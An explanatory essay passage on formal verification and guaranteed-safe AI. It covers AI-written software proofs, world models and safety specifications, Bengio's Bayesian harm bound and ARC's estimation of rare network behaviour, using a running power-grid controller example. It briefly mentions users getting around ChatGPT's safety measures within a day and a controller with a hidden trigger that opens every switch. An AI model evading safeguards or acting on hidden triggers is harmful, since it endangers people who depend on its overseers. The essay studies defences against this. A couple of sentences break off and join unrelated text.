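Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years.

The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes, but can try only some of the possible inputs. The team turned the tests into claims about every input under 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 10 to the power of 150 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they proved the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The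 work took a few weeks.

Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of a proof tool called Rocq checked them, so people don't have to trust the AI. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*, before the project, that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

The proofs are far too long for people to read. They run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. An error like that could let a long message overwrite the timetable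 program's table.

These proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover code loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. They establish only the property the team wrote down. The trigger program could pass the same test, because opening every switch doesn't count as a crash.

The engineers could write a better property that is still the wrong one to prove. For example, they could prove that controller B never opens every switch without a valid signature from the manufacturer. The proof would be correct, but the controller could still open every switch in response to a forged command that carries a valid signature. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and what to assume.

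Even a proof of security depends on definitions and assumptions that could be wrong. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the main software library of the messaging app Signal, such as the secrecy of the exchange that starts a conversation. The proofs contain about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions and descriptions of the processor, 0.4 per cent of the total, which people must get right. Security proofs of this kind usually also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Such assumptions can fail, as the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December show.

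A mistake can also lie in software that the proof assumes is correct. *Who Watches the Watchers* reports a bug in the unproved code underlying lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties were proved and what the proof assumes.

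### Proofs about the physical world

The grid operator wants to know that the hospitals will keep their power, which depends on much more than software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 other researchers, proposes guarantees for AI systems that act in the physical world. Each guarantee needs three components:

- a *world model* of the AI's surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, as the grid checker's test for harm does;
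- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate, open to inspection, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The certificate can be a proof that harm never occurs or a reliable upper limit on its probability. If neither is available, the verifier can estimate that limit, and the estimate becomes accurate as the verifier gets more computing time.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After engineers developed better theory, the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. Tests alone have not been enough for AI either. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release.

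The world model in this proposal serves a different purpose from the one in Gao's checker. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for *more* than can really happen. The grid's model can then allow any message to arrive at any time, as in the case of the device that limits how many substations can open their switches at once.

The more events a model allows, the harder it is to prove that a plan is safe. If the model lets every power line fail in the same minute, no plan can keep the hospitals supplied, so the designers have to rule out some events. Suppose they assume that demand never rises by more than 1 gigawatt in a minute, and prove that the grid can cope with any such rise. If a million home batteries then start charging at 5 kilowatts each within the same second, demand rises by 5 gigawatts. The city loses power even though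 the proof contains no mistake, because the designers' assumption about demand was false.

### The critics and a change of plan in Britain

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things. Even with such rules, Dickson says, software could hardly obtain data about the world's starting state that is accurate enough to derive strong guarantees. Another critic says in the FAR.AI talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

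One answer is that a guarantee doesn't need a complete model. Engineers calculate the strength of a bridge without tracking its atoms, and they add a margin for what they leave out. This argument works well where a simple barrier stands between the AI and the harm, as at the substations. It is much weaker for an AI that can email the grid's security plans to a contractor, because the harm then depends on what people do, for which nobody has a reliable upper limit.

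Defenders can also reply that the past is a poor guide because AI is making proofs easier to produce and attackers more capable. This year's software proofs support the claim that proofs are getting easier. But Dickson's point was about knowledge of the world, which easier proofs don't supply.

Even in software, someone has to compare the mathematical description with the real thing. According to OpenNET, the Anthropic project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95 per cent of the time, and the differences were known special cases. A power company can't make the same comparison because it can't run its real grid for 20 years even twice.

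Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. The original plan was to support specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that ordinary frontier AI had advanced so quickly that improving the tools themselves would achieve more. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI.

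According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now focuses on a broader mathematical toolkit and its use in cybersecurity. Dalrymple has become its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, now directs it. ARIA says it still believes in the original vision and attributes the shift to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics' arguments. Still, the new focus is on the area where proofs have worked best so far.

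Other researchers want the world model itself to be easier to analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should build a simplified symbolic model alongside its learned one, with a measurable error between them, so it can detect and correct departures from its specification. A small measured error would not be enough for the grid, because a model that omits forged commands can still match the records. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety, because errors can also enter through the system's observations, memory, planning or later updates.

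### Keeping every plausible world model

A checker that relies on one world model may misjudge an action if that model is wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2024) keep many candidate models and judge each action by the still-plausible model that gives the highest probability of harm.

Each candidate i starts with a *prior probability* P(i). As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of candidates that predicted the data well and lowers the others, giving an updated probability P(i | data). Call the true model i\*. Nobody knows which candidate it is, but its probability is unlikely to fall very far. For any small δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

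P(i\* | data) ≥ δ × P(i\*) at all times.

This follows from a bet in which a gambler starts with €1 and always has a fortune equal to the probability that all the candidates together assigned to the data so far, divided by the probability that the true model assigned to them. If the data come from the true model, these bets are fair at best, so the gambler has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching €100. The true model's updated probability equals its prior divided by the gambler's fortune, so it has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its prior. The argument doesn't require the days to be independent or alike, which matters for a grid that changes from year to year.

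The checker can now choose a threshold α below δ × P(i\*) and keep every candidate whose probability is at least α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model is always among them, so

P(harm | action, true model) ≤ the largest P(harm | action, i) among the candidates kept.

This would catch controller B. Suppose the company has two candidate models. The first has a 99 per cent prior and contains no forged commands, and the second has a 1 per cent prior and gives forged commands a 5 per cent chance each year. The company sets δ at 1 per cent and α just below 0.01 per cent. After five years without a forgery, the second model's probability has fallen only from 1 per cent to about 0.78 per cent. The checker therefore keeps it, calculates a 64 per cent risk of a blackout over 20 years and refuses controller B. The second model would fall below the threshold only after about 90 years without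 a forgery.

Bengio and colleagues also give a version of the bound that accounts for how improbable a candidate has become. It multiplies each candidate's current probability by its predicted risk, divides by δ × P(i\*) and uses the largest result. In the company's example, δ × P(i\*) is at least 0.0001, so a candidate with a one-in-a-million probability could raise the limit to at most 1 per cent, even if it predicted certain disaster.

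### If the true model is missing

The theorem assumes that the true model is one of the candidates. If the company had only the first model, its limit for controller B would be zero, although the real risk is 64 per cent. Five quiet years, or even 50, would not correct this. A false candidate can still help if it predicts at least as much harm as the true model and stays above the threshold, but when the true model is missing, the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a candidate exists.

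The company could add a candidate for every imaginable disaster. Some candidates would predict a blackout after almost any action, including installing controller A, and the checker would refuse everything until the data ruled them out. Choosing the threshold involves the same difficulty, because the company doesn't know the true model's prior. It may discard the true model if it guesses too high, and it keeps more false alarms if it guesses too low.

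The factors of RSA-2048 pose a further problem because the bound requires the exact probability of harm under each candidate. Even if a candidate correctly states that a mathematician publishes the factors on Wednesday, the checker still has to work out what the substation network does with them. The mathematics assumes a reasoner that has already drawn every consequence of its models, and such a reasoner would already know the factors. The bound therefore covers uncertainty about which world the grid is in, but not uncertainty about the results of calculations the checker can't carry out.

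Since 2025, Bengio has worked on this at LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI. An honest predictor like Scientist AI could estimate the probability of harm, but the guarantee above applies only to exact probabilities.

### Estimating rare behaviour without running the network

The Alignment Research Center wants to calculate the probability of catastrophe from a network's structure. *Competing with sampling* describes its more modest current goal, which is to predict a network's outputs more accurately than its researchers could by running the network on random inputs.

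Wu and Hilton had already put this kind of estimation to an experimental test. Let M be the network, D the distribution from which its inputs come, and C a test that returns 1 when the output shows the behaviour in question. They wanted to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x comes from D.

Their networks were language models with one, two or four layers, and the rare behaviour was ranking one particular word or word fragment as the most likely to come next. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. In that many runs, ordinary sampling would turn up a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 inputs only about half the time.

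One of the methods split the network's final internal state into two parts and treated them as independent. It could then pair each of the 65,536 recorded first parts with every recorded second part, producing 4.3 billion artificial cases. A grid operator could similarly pair every recorded wind speed with every recorded temperature. But if strong winds tend to come with cold weather, the artificial cases will include too few cold storms.

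Methods of this kind performed better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the team then turned to simpler networks. Parulekar and Liu later developed a scoring rule for comparing such methods, because an estimate that is too low can hide a failure and one that is too high can waste the auditors' time.

The newest result, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, estimates the average output of a network with random parameters without running the network on any input. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to each sum.

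For example, suppose a single unit receives an input that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and replaces negative numbers with 0. A short calculation gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random runs would typically miss this by about 0.006, and reducing the error tenfold would take a million runs.

In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its total again roughly follows a bell curve. The method calculates the mean and spread of these totals, corrects for their departures from a bell curve, and repeats this layer by layer. For wide networks, it gave clearly more accurate estimates than random sampling. The paper also uses the method to estimate low probabilities.

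A small error in the assumed distribution can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose a unit's total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an alarm triggers when the total exceeds 6. The probability of an alarm is about one in a billion. If the real standard deviation is 1.2, it is about one in 3.5 million, nearly 300 times as high.

Random networks are untrained, and training creates structure that makes parts of a network depend on each other. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method has to work on trained networks to be useful in practice. The centre is working on this, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks.

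*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's long-term plan, which is to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. The center conjectures that, for any network design, some method based on the network's structure can do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design.

An estimator that only matched sampling would not be enough for the substation network, because sampling never produces the factors. If D consists of messages with random digits, even a perfect estimator would correctly give those messages a negligible chance of causing a blackout. The engineers would have to include the real possibility in D, for instance as a 5 per cent chance that a message contains two numbers whose product is RSA-2048. The estimator would then have to trace those numbers through a trained network given their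 product but not their digits, which no published method can do.
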